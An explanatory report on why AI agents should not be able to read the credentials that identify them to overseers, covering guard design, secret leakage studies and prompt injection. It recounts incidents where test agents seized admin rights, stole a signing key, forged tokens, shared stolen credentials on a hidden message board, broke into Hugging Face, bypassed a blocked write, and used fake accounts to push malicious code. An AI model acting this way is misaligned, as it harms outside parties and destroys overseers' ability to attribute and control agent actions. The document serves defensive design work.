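# Keeping AI agents away from the credentials that identify them to their overseers

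## What goes wrong if an agent can read the credential that identifies it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Someone gives it a task, such as fixing a bug. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model decides on the next command. These agents edit files, install packages, call online services and start other programs, often for hours without a person watching. Here, "agent" means the model and every program it starts, because a command has the same effect whether it comes from the model or from a script the model launched.

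A service that receives a request from an agent usually identifies the sender by a credential, which is data, such as a password, token or key, that proves an identity or a permission to another system. An agent's overseers use its identity credential to tell which agent performed an action. Most of what an agent does is read and copy data, and a credential is only data. If the agent can open the file that holds its identity credential, then the agent, or anyone who gains influence over it, can use the credential in ways its overseers never intended.

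### Two coding agents and a guard

Suppose a company runs two coding agents. Agent A maintains the billing software and agent B maintains the website. Each project's code is kept in its own repository, a store of files with their full history, on an outside code-hosting service. When an agent finishes a change, it "pushes" the change (uploads it to the repository). Each agent is allowed to push only to its own project's repository.

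The harness is the software that calls the model, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with its own files and limited network access. A guard outside the agent sits between the sandboxes and the code host, where it checks the agent's requests and can refuse them. The guard also keeps the audit log, which people use later to reconstruct what happened.

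In a normal push, A's request leaves the sandbox with A's identity credential attached. The guard recognises A, finds the rule that allows A to push to billing, adds the credential that the code host accepts, and forwards the change. It then writes and signs a log entry with the time, agent, repository and outcome. Refused requests get an entry too.

Commercial systems have much the same parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for the company's Claude models that separates the harness, the sandbox and an append-only log of everything that happens in a session. In the first version, all three shared one container.

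### What a credential proves

The guard has to establish who is making a request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). The log is used later to establish who took an action (attribution). Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, want overseers to be able to tell which agent did what, on whose behalf, and with what authorization.

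Succeeding at one of these does not guarantee the others. The guard can identify B correctly and still refuse its push to billing. Attribution can fail even when every other check succeeds. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a call that comes from a known program with a valid credential and passes every formal check, yet that nobody can trace to a person. It considers such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate. Attribution can also fail without any theft. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared credentials among the causes, and if A and B used the same token, the log could show only that one of them had made a push. Even separate tokens may not be enough when one agent hands work to another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that recent work on delegation covers who may act, but that tracing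 who caused an outcome along a chain of agents remains largely an open problem.

Systems authenticate each other in a few basic ways. A password is a secret that the user reveals at each login, so anyone who intercepts it can log in too. A bearer token is a long string of characters issued by a service, which accepts any request that carries the token, whoever sent it.

A digital signature avoids sending the secret. The signer keeps a private key, also called the signing key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and a message to compute a value that anyone with the public key can check. Changing a single character of the message makes the check fail, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. But the private key still has to be stored somewhere, often in a short file, and a copy of that file can be used to sign just as well as the original.

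The US standards institute NIST defines authentication in its *Glossary* of digital identity as proof that a claimant possesses and controls something tied to an account. Authentication therefore shows the guard that the sender holds A's token. Concluding that the sender is A requires assuming that nobody else holds it.

### Three credentials and three failures

The arrangement with A and B contains an identity token for each agent, a service credential that gives access to the code host, and a log-signing key. Each causes a different kind of damage if exposed.

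If B's identity token is in a folder that A can read, A can attach it to a push to the website. The guard looks up the token, finds that it belongs to B and that B may push there, forwards the change and writes a log entry naming B. Every component has worked as designed, yet A has impersonated B. That entry is false, and even the true entries about B are open to doubt, since any push in B's name could have come from A. A less obvious problem is that A can read its own token. A could pass it to B or to a program on another machine, and work done there would then be logged as A's. Bengio and colleagues ask for credentials that are "non-transferable by the agent". A bearer token that the agent can read doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent can copy it and pass it on.

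The service credential belongs to the guard. The code host has an account for the company but none for A or B. If A's sandbox contains a copy of the credential and can reach the code host over the network, A can push directly to the website, bypassing the guard's rules and log. The code host's own records would show a push by the company, but not which agent made it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that operate cloud systems, blocks such bypasses by having services reject every credential except the guarding component's. This works only while that credential stays with the guarding component.

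The guard signs each log entry with the log-signing key so that an auditor can tell a genuine entry from one that somebody added later. An agent that has the key and can write to the log can forge an entry in which B deleted a file, or a manager approved a push, and the signature will be valid. The key alone does not let the agent erase older entries, and a copy of the log held elsewhere could reveal a substitution. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design for agent credentials in which the key that signs records is separate from the keys that authenticate the agent, and the agent holds none of them.

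Many agents in use have no such key to protect. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found that each agent writes its own transcript to files that its tools can modify. Two of the three rewrote their transcripts, without needing a key, when the researchers tried this in the least restricted permission mode.

Real systems also use one credential for both access and identification. Ganesan describes coding agents that inherit the developer's token. Because the token identifies the developer, the service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, and a single leak causes two of the failures at once.

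### Stealing a key and misusing it

If A copies the service credential, the copy works from any machine until someone revokes it, even after the company has deleted A's sandbox. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. Anthropic says that with its first design, an attacker who had the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

Now suppose the credential stays with a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to the agent's request. (The guard in the example also acts as one.) A cannot copy the credential, but it can still misuse it by asking for a push that contains a harmful change to the billing code. This is a smaller problem than theft because A has to stay connected to the broker, the company can refuse or record each use, and A loses access when the broker stops serving it. Even so, one bad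 push to billing may do serious harm.

Secure hardware leaves the same gap. Ganesan's design, which has not yet been fully implemented, keeps the agent's keys in chips that do not release them, but other code on the machine can still request a signature. The component that holds the keys should refuse requests from any process it did not launch. However, Ganesan concedes that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process made a request, and that an adversary with administrator rights defeats the check.

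Even a perfectly protected identity credential doesn't reveal an agent's intentions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that proving a trusted process is at the other end doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. To guard against misuse, an overseer has to rely on other measures, such as narrow permissions, human approval and good records.

### Sole control, reversed

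For people, the rule is that the signer alone should control the key. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) requires that anyone making an advanced electronic signature can be highly confident of having "sole control" of the signing data, meaning that nobody else can use it. NIST similarly defines a public-key certificate, which ties a name to a public key, as indicating that the named person has sole control of the private key. Sole control is meant to stop signers from denying what they signed. If only Maria could have used the key, she cannot later claim that someone else signed the contract. She also has a strong reason to protect the key, because she will be held responsible for whatever is signed with it.

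A supervised agent's identity, by contrast, is convincing only if the agent does not control the key that proves it. Overseers use the key to find out which program sent a request, not to obtain the agent's consent, and they need to know this most when they distrust the agent's output. If agent A alone controls its key, A decides when the key signs, for which program and on whose behalf, so the evidence about A comes from A itself. An agent also has no legal standing and cannot be held responsible for giving its key away. The key's role is closer to that of a postmark than to that of the signature on a letter. A postmark is useful evidence of where and when a letter was posted because the letter writer does not control the postmarking stamp.

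Some recent designs give the agent its own key. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each agent holds a key pair and signs its requests. Its identifier is a hash (a short fingerprint) of its public key, so no agent can freely pick its own. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese national scheme in which the private key never leaves the agent. These designs mainly address the case where an organisation receives a request from an agent it has never met and wants to turn away senders without credentials. An agent-held key is adequate for that, and ATI adds separate checks on each tool call. Such a key is less useful for supervision. In the Chinese scheme, sub-agents that share their parent's key produce signatures that nobody can tell apart from the parent's, so a signature can be traced only to the group.

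Part of the disagreement may be about whether the agent includes the harness. If the harness holds the key where no command from the model can reach it, one designer might call it the agent's own key and another might call it a key outside the agent. That arrangement would pass the test here under either description.

If the agent doesn't hold its own key, someone else must. Whoever holds the key can act as the agent, so a company could push a bad change itself and blame the agent. This hardly matters while the company is only supervising its own agents. A customer or a court would have more reason to worry, and would want a record that neither the agent nor the company can rewrite.

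### Why an agent might misuse a key

By far the best-known reason is prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Suppose a stranger files a bug report against the billing software that contains instructions to any AI that reads it, and A follows them. This can happen because the user's request and the stranger's text reach the model as parts of one input. In Anthropic's first design, where credentials sat beside the code that Claude wrote, an injection "only had to convince Claude to read its own environment". Li and colleagues class this kind of attack as a case of the confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority.

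An agent might also misuse a credential without any outsider involved. If the guard refuses A's push and a working credential lies in a nearby file, A might use it to finish its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists reward hacking (completing a task in unintended ways to earn the reward) and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of a July 2026 incident in which the company's models obtained a signing key and forged administrator credentials.

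A model might also work against its overseers on purpose, to hide what it has done or to escape a restriction. Bengio and colleagues already regard behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. Such an agent would probably gain more from the log-signing key than from access to another repository.

A package that A installs may also contain a malicious script, which runs with A's permissions and can read any file A can read. Ganesan treats such code as a separate adversary. Training the model better doesn't stop a script that is already running, because the script can take the key without the model outputting anything about it.

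These cases can look identical in the log, with a valid credential attached to an action that nobody wanted. An overseer who keeps the key out of the sandbox does not have to predict which one will occur.

### What a guard has to satisfy

The standard test for a guard comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force that considered computers shared by people with different security clearances. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access who could run his own programs, a description that roughly fits a coding agent. The report proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do.

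Anderson set three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its checks are worthless. The system must always invoke it, and any programs exempt from its checks become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case. The report applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. GCOS III suspended its memory checks while its supervisor program worked on a user's behalf, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely.

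For A and B, the guard is unavoidable if there is no other route to the code host. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states the general condition that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. A service credential in the sandbox would give the agent another way. The guard is tamper-proof if A cannot change its program or rules and cannot reach the log-signing key. The guard must also be checkable, and a short program with explicit rules is easier to check than a second language model that judges each request.

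Li and colleagues graded current defences for agents by the same three criteria. A rule in the prompt, such as "push only to billing", fails all three, because the model may not follow it, other text in the same input can override it, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond. They argue that the check must be outside the model, but that this isn't enough, because a check covers only the path it sits on. For example, Gemini CLI's file tool blocks writes outside the permitted folder. The researchers ran it five times with a real model and no planted attack, and each time the model wrote the file through the command line instead. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write.

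Anderson's reference monitor also presupposes positive identification of every user at all times, and leaves the means of identification to other measures. A guard can therefore meet all three requirements and still apply the wrong permissions. When A presents B's token, the guard applies B's permissions to A, even though nothing can bypass the guard, nobody has tampered with it, and its code is correct.

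## Why are secrets so often within reach of an agent that runs code?

In the example of the two coding agents, B's token was in a folder that A could read. Mistakes like this are easy to make because an operating system decides what a program may do mainly based on which user is running it.

Every running program, or process, belongs to a user account, and the operating system checks that account against a file's permissions when the process tries to open the file. A process that starts another process normally passes on its account. If an agent's harness runs under a developer's account, so do the commands the model writes and the install scripts of any packages those commands download. The system gives a script that nobody has read the same access as a test the developer asked for. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) point out in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*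 that a coding agent on a personal laptop has the same access as the laptop's owner, including to secrets and logins.

An agent that runs code often has what security researchers call ambient authority, which is power a program has because of where it runs, whether or not its task requires it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose container holds cloud storage credentials. The agent can use them at any time, even while processing files written by strangers.

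Ambient authority caused less trouble when people chose which programs to run and each program did much the same thing every time. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company's automation service runs all the parts of a job in one "trust domain" by default, so they can reach each other's data. GitHub considers this useful for predictable automation, because the parts combine easily and run fast, but dangerous for agents, which read untrusted text and decide what to do as they go.

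A sandbox helps only with the secrets that stay outside it, and people often put secrets inside because the agent's tools need them.

### Where the secrets are

A program that calls an online service needs a key every time it starts, so developers save the key in a configuration file. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, and the settings for each connection are stored in such a file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) criticises setup guides for popular MCP tools that tell users to write the key directly into this file. File permissions can keep out other users of the machine, but they do not separate two programs that belong to the same user, so an agent that can read the configuration can read the key.

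GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in public changes to code on GitHub during 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect the growth in public changes, which rose by 43%, and the many detectors for AI services that GitGuardian added that year. The company also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it checked them. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (Truffle Security, 2026) reports that those credentials still worked in July 2026, and that half of them had been public for more than two years. Both companies sell software that detects leaked secrets, so they benefit from large numbers.

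These counts cover secrets that people published by mistake, but an agent can read a secret long before anyone publishes it. Companies mostly use agents on private code, where secrets are more common. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Agents can also copy keys into code themselves. Over 2025, 3.2% of the public changes that listed Claude Code as a co-author contained a secret, about twice the overall rate, although the gap had closed by December.

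Data from an attack show more directly what an agent might find on a machine. Shai-Hulud 2 was malware that spread through code packages and collected secrets from any machine that installed one. GitGuardian analysed the data taken from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each valid secret was in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build output and editor configuration. The machine counts on GitGuardian's website imply that 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, though its full report gives about 30%. The machines were not a random sample, and 59% were automated build machines rather than personal workstations, though agents run on both.

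An environment variable is a named value that a process receives when it starts. Developers like to keep keys in environment variables because this keeps them out of the code. GitGuardian recommends this for MCP, with a dedicated secrets manager supplying the values. This protects against accidental publication but does little to stop an agent from reading the key, because a process normally passes its environment variables to every process it starts, including those that don't need the key.

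Goel tested this with a small agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the environment contained secrets, they leaked into output, logs or network requests in all ten runs. After Goel removed them, none leaked in any run, and the agent still completed its task every time. In a separate scenario, Goel planted malicious instructions in the repository and tried to filter them out. Secrets leaked in nine of ten runs without the filter and in five of ten with it. Ten runs of one model on invented tasks cannot show how often leaks happen in practice. The difference makes sense, though, because a filter has to catch each malicious instruction, while even a model that follows one can't leak a secret that isn't in its environment.

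Even if a key is never in a file or an environment variable, it has to be in the memory of the program that uses it. Operating systems normally prevent one process from reading another's memory, but they make exceptions, for example for debugging. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page calls it a weakness that a user can examine the memory of any of their own processes, because one compromised program can then extract credentials from the others. Yama, an optional part of Linux, can restrict this, but that doesn't help if the agent's own process holds the key. The agent software also needs a key to reach the company that runs the model, so, as Vyskočil and colleagues point out, that key has to be hidden from the component that is supposed to use it.

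Cloud platforms have reduced the need to store keys. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives each rented machine a local service that supplies temporary credentials and replaces them often. Only software on that machine can reach the service, but that includes scripts the agent starts as well as the company's own programs. A stolen credential soon expires, but an agent still on the machine can request a new one unless someone has blocked its access to the service.

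Secrets also reach the agent through program output. When a command finishes, the harness copies what it printed into the model's context, the text that the model reads before deciding on its next step. The model needs the output to find out, for example, whether a test passed. If the program also printed a key, the model may repeat it in a public comment or pass it to another tool. Developers write diagnostic messages for themselves, so most programs don't separate those messages from what a model will read. Goel describes how this can also expose secrets from outside the sandbox. An agent may be allowed to start a build on another machine that has more powerful credentials and then read the build's log, where an error message may contain one of those credentials.

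### Credential leaks in agent skills

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how common such leaks are in skills, which are add-ons for an agent that contain written instructions for the model and usually some scripts. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills, 10% of the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a large open marketplace, on 12 February 2026.

The researchers first searched the sample for words and patterns associated with credentials, and then analysed the surrounding text and code. This left 3,156 skills that might handle credentials unsafely. They tested each one with Claude Code in an isolated container, using fake credentials with unique markers so that they could trace any leak to the skill that caused it. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing a planted instruction, such as one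 to output the key.

The runs flagged 1,427 skills. Three reviewers then checked each skill's behavior against its documentation and cleared 907, since many skills have a legitimate reason to send a key to a service. The remaining 520 leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 on purpose. That is 3.1% of the sample, or about 6% of the skills that matched the first search. The true share may be higher, because the code analysis did not follow a key from one variable to another and each run was limited to two minutes.

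Information exposure, which covers credentials in logs, debug output and responses from services, affected 352 of the 437 careless skills (80.5%) and accounted for 73.5% of the individual flaws in them. The typical cause was a print statement that a developer had added for testing and forgotten to remove. This would have been fairly harmless if only the developer had seen the output, but agent software passes it to the model.

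The published files of 107 skills contained credentials, and some of these skills also had the print problem. In 72% of these cases, the project's history contained signs that a developer had used an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants are spreading bad habits. That is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the skills without this flaw were also written with AI help. Deleting a credential did not always end its exposure, because more than 50 independent copies of the repositories still contained credentials that had been deleted from the originals.

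The study cannot show how often agents can read their own identity credentials. The researchers supplied the keys, so they measured what skills do when a key is within reach, and real agents may have one within reach more or less often. They also sorted credentials by technical type, such as API keys, database passwords and private keys, without recording whether any overseer used them to tell agents apart. A GitHub token might identify one agent, a developer or a whole company. The 3.1% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of agents that could impersonate another agent. But the same mechanism applies to identity tokens, because a token that a program prints ends up in the context just as a database password would.

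### One context for every tool

Once a secret is in the context, it stays there while the model uses other tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with how an operating system handles programs. The paper compares the model to an untrusted user, the context to memory, and the software that runs the tools to the kernel, the core of the system that controls access to everything else. An operating system gives each process its own memory, so if one program reads a protected file and passes a result to another, the second sees only the result.

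The results from all of an agent's tools go into the same context, so they are not kept separate. If an agent looks up a password and then a weather forecast, the model reads both, and an instruction hidden in the forecast can influence what it does with the password. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source assistants (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found no attempt in any of them to isolate one tool's data from another's. In all four, the code that restricts access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text.

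The researchers tried 16 attacks on these assistants, including the theft of stored credentials. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. The other three assistants resisted the credential theft and prevented an attacker from reading their environment variables. But a malicious skill could read another skill's private data in Nanobot and NemoClaw, and one user could obtain another user's data in all four assistants. A sandbox around the whole assistant can therefore protect secrets outside it while the tools and users inside can still reach each other's data. The study excluded coding agents because their environments are usually more tightly controlled, so its success rates may not apply to agents like A and B.

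Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data the call needs. This should limit how far a leaked key can spread. It would not stop a program from opening a file that belongs to the same user account, and ordinary operating systems don't either. To protect a credential, the agent's programs would also have to run under a different account or on a different machine from the one that holds it.

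### Telling the model to keep a secret

Instructing a model never to read or reveal a key is easy and will often work, but like the rule "push only to billing", the instruction can't stop a model that doesn't follow it. Vyskočil and colleagues report from experience that agents don't always follow such instructions, and that an agent may apologise for breaking one and break it again shortly afterwards. They know of no training method that guarantees obedience.

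Text from strangers can also override an instruction. In the skills study, Chen and colleagues found 237 skills that generally behaved well on ordinary tasks but leaked the key when the material they processed contained a planted instruction. To guard against such overrides, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a coding-agent harness that treats every tool call as an untrusted request and checks it against permissions stored outside the conversation.

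Lists of forbidden commands are not much better. They have the same gap as Gemini CLI's file check, since Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that got around a ban on one command by using another program. Adding a second model to watch the first can help, but the same text may deceive both. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security risks in AI-assisted programming, concludes that better detection can reduce these risks but not eliminate them, and that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority.

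### What a vault leaves exposed

Many companies keep their secrets in a vault, a service that stores them in encrypted form and releases them to approved programs. A vault gives developers less reason to keep their own copies, lets administrators replace a key in one place, and can record each release. But it doesn't protect a secret after releasing it.

Suppose the company moves the code host's credential into a vault, and A's process fetches it before each push. The vault confirms that the request comes from an approved process and releases the credential. The credential is now in the memory of A's process, and perhaps also in an environment variable or a debug message. The vault would record a proper release to A, but not what A's programs did with the credential afterwards.

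Issuing credentials that expire quickly would reduce the damage. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends that agents get a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. An agent could still misuse a credential before it expired, and could get another for as long as the service kept approving its requests. Vyskočil and colleagues are stricter and say that no such secret should be anywhere the agent can move freely, whether a container or a whole virtual machine. Something outside that environment, such as a credential broker, then has to use the credential for the agent.

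GitHub wanted its workflow agents to have no access to secrets, but found that this goal conflicts with usefulness because a coding agent needs compilers, scripts and much of the machine's existing setup. The company moved the keys for the model and the tools into separate containers, then gave the agent a read-only view of the machine's files, with empty folders covering selected locations. The agent could still read a secret stored somewhere that nobody had thought to cover. GitGuardian's finding of eight copies per secret suggests that this could easily happen.

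## Have AI agents taken or forged credentials in practice?

In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing obtained administrator rights on one of the company's internal services. They later took the service's signing key and used it to forge credentials that the service accepted. Agents in the same tests also used credentials they had found or stolen to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this account comes from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August 2026.

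The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, so one of the few things they could reach was a package service inside the company, which fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. Some of the test's tasks may be impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for other ways to pass.

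### One credential for many workloads

OpenAI deliberately gave many research workloads (jobs on its machines, here usually an agent in its sandbox) the same credential for the package service. The agents were supposed to use it to install software. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave each other notes, at first to ask for files that their tasks needed, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents didn't have to break in to do this, because the credential already allowed it.

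As in the case of A and B sharing a token, the credential could not show which agent had left a note, and the service could not use it to let one agent write notes and refuse another. Nor could anyone have worked out how many agents were involved by counting credentials. OpenAI did have other evidence, mainly transcripts of each model's reasoning and actions. It gave about 1,300 of them to two outside groups, the nonprofit METR and Redwood Research (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

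On June 26, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in the service to gain administrator rights. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. Such accounts have their own credentials, so they may keep working after someone revokes the shared one. The agents then ran commands as the service itself until it failed under the load on July 4.

OpenAI's responders took the service offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version with the flawed function blocked. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, but the rebuilt service still accepted some requests without a credential, which limited how much this helped attribution. By July 8, agents had a new message board, where they posted anonymously. A shared credential at least narrows the sender down to the agents that hold it. Removing it makes agents easier to tell apart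 only if each must then present its own.

### A key that outlives the accounts

On July 13, agents got into the package service through a different flaw and took the key it used to sign administrator tokens. In June they had needed the service to issue them a token, but with the key they could make tokens themselves.

Services like OpenAI's give each user a signed token stating who the user is and what they may do. A token forged with the real signing key passes the signature check. OpenAI's service accepted a forged administrator token, and within half an hour the agents were using it to list the service's users, groups and permissions.

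Deleting an account or revoking a token cancels one credential, but whoever has the signing key can make another. Short token lifetimes don't solve this, because the forger sets the expiry date. The company has to replace the key and make the service reject everything signed with the old one, including genuine tokens. OpenAI points out that agents that could generate new administrator credentials did not need to keep a hidden program running on the service.

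On July 20, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Removing the accounts alone would not have been enough, because anyone with a copy of the signing key could have regained administrator access as long as a service accepted its signatures. The responders also started rebuilding the affected systems and cut the research sandboxes off from the package service, which OpenAI later removed from that environment.

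The agents forged a credential at Hugging Face too. On July 12, one of them made a token with signing material taken from the company and downloaded a private file from a user's account. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and did not know which model had powered the attack. The agents were using credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's own users and services, so the credentials did not link the attack to OpenAI.

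OpenAI didn't know that its agents were behind the intrusion either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies made the connection on July 20, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside platform. The stolen credentials had hidden who was acting, but they became some of the best evidence of who had taken them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service.

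### Secrets left for the next run

On July 19, in a separate test run, agents using a different internal model found key material left over from the earlier activity in a part of the package service that anyone could read without logging in. The material was encrypted, but the means to decrypt it were there too, along with code for forging tokens. Six days after the original theft, the agents issued themselves a new administrator credential, which the service accepted.

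Deleting a sandbox at the end of a run does not remove anything the agent copied to shared storage. The later agents only had to come across some files and understand what they were for, which was much easier than finding an unknown flaw to get the key, as the first group had to do. A company that judges an agent by what it can break into by itself would therefore underestimate what it can do with files another agent left behind. Retiring the first model would not have helped either, because the second had gone through different training in the later stages, where developers shape much of a model's behaviour.

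Agents also deliberately passed credentials to each other. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. Another agent, running the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. By the time a company stops the agent that stole a credential, other agents may have it. Searching for every copy is slow and may miss some, so revoking the credential is safer.

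### Four warnings

In late May, well before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know about the board or understand how much it mattered.

On June 27, the day after agents had made themselves administrators, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning in the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, and it continued for another week. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but part of it may be that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

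Responders to the July 4 outage found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They treated this as a security incident and fixed the flaw behind it, but cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI reports no alert when agents took the signing key six days later.

The alert that led to the end of the tests came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. The monitoring tool had flagged roles belonging to the package service for making unusual requests to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. The identities were valid, but they belonged to a service rather than to any agent, and OpenAI connected the requests to ExploitGym only afterwards. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a central store, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. At 16:48, an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more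 than five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for severe alerts from the systems that monitor its models' written reasoning. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. A similar limit on July 19 could have stopped the agents before they read the secrets, if someone had worked out which run to pause. OpenAI is also developing tools to halt runs by type of workload, agent or task. It plans consistent monitoring of identity and access across its research systems, more isolated sandboxes, and tripwires (decoys that raise an alarm when touched). It also wants to train models to stay within their permissions even when they find exposed credentials.

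Most of these changes would contain agents better or catch them sooner. The published plan does not give each agent its own identity credential, so responders may still have to work out from other evidence which agent made a suspicious call.

### Would ordinary safeguards have stopped it?

The incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without its production system prompts (standing instructions to the model), the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, or its automatic review of risky actions. It also gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. The model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype, trained to be persistent and never intended for release.

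OpenAI argues its production safeguards would have flagged the activity. In preliminary experiments, its automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The production software and system prompt also made models over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the task. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

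These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after the incident, when it already knew what the monitors needed to catch. Production safeguards only protect the places where a company uses them, and in this case the most capable and least restrained agents were inside the company, near its own keys. A large reduction in the rate of bad behaviour also helps less if one success is enough, as it was with the signing key, which later agents didn't have to steal again.

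Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation as July 7 to July 13. That period includes the theft of the signing key and the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the creation of administrator accounts in June or the reuse of the key on July 19. OpenAI is the only public source for those events, although it had little to gain by inventing them.

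### Fake accounts and stolen developer tokens

An agent can also use a false identity without stealing anything. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a hacking challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several GitHub accounts under invented identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The accounts were technically valid, and GitHub could check that a message came from an account's holder, but not whether the holder was a person or whether one agent held several accounts. In a separate run, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent published its own GitHub credentials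 so that agents in other runs could use the account. Later agents found and used such accounts, so even an account that an agent had opened for itself did not reliably identify that agent. Hiding keys from the agent would not have prevented any of this. AISI's remedies are tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

In the package attacks of 2025, outsiders stole credentials, mostly from developers, without needing any AI agent to misbehave. The s1ngularity attack in August compromised packages of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The first wave of the Shai-Hulud malware followed in September and infected more than 500 packages in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, explains that the malware used stolen credentials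 to log in to the registry as the developers and publish infected versions of their packages, much as agent A could push code in B's name. CISA told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately, but many evidently did not. After the second wave in November, which supplied GitGuardian's data on secrets per machine, Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) cited an estimate by the security company Wiz that over 60% of the stolen registry tokens still worked in early December. The 400,000 in that title counts possible secrets, and DefendEdge's *Major Web Attacks* reports that investigators had confirmed only about 2.5% of them as genuine.

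### How often does this happen?

Case reports can show that a kind of misconduct is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens, because that requires knowing how many agents had the opportunity and did nothing wrong. *The Decoder*'s article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by gaining privileges they were not supposed to have. There is no matching count of all the runs in which such an incident could have happened, and METR has asked companies to start logging incidents systematically.

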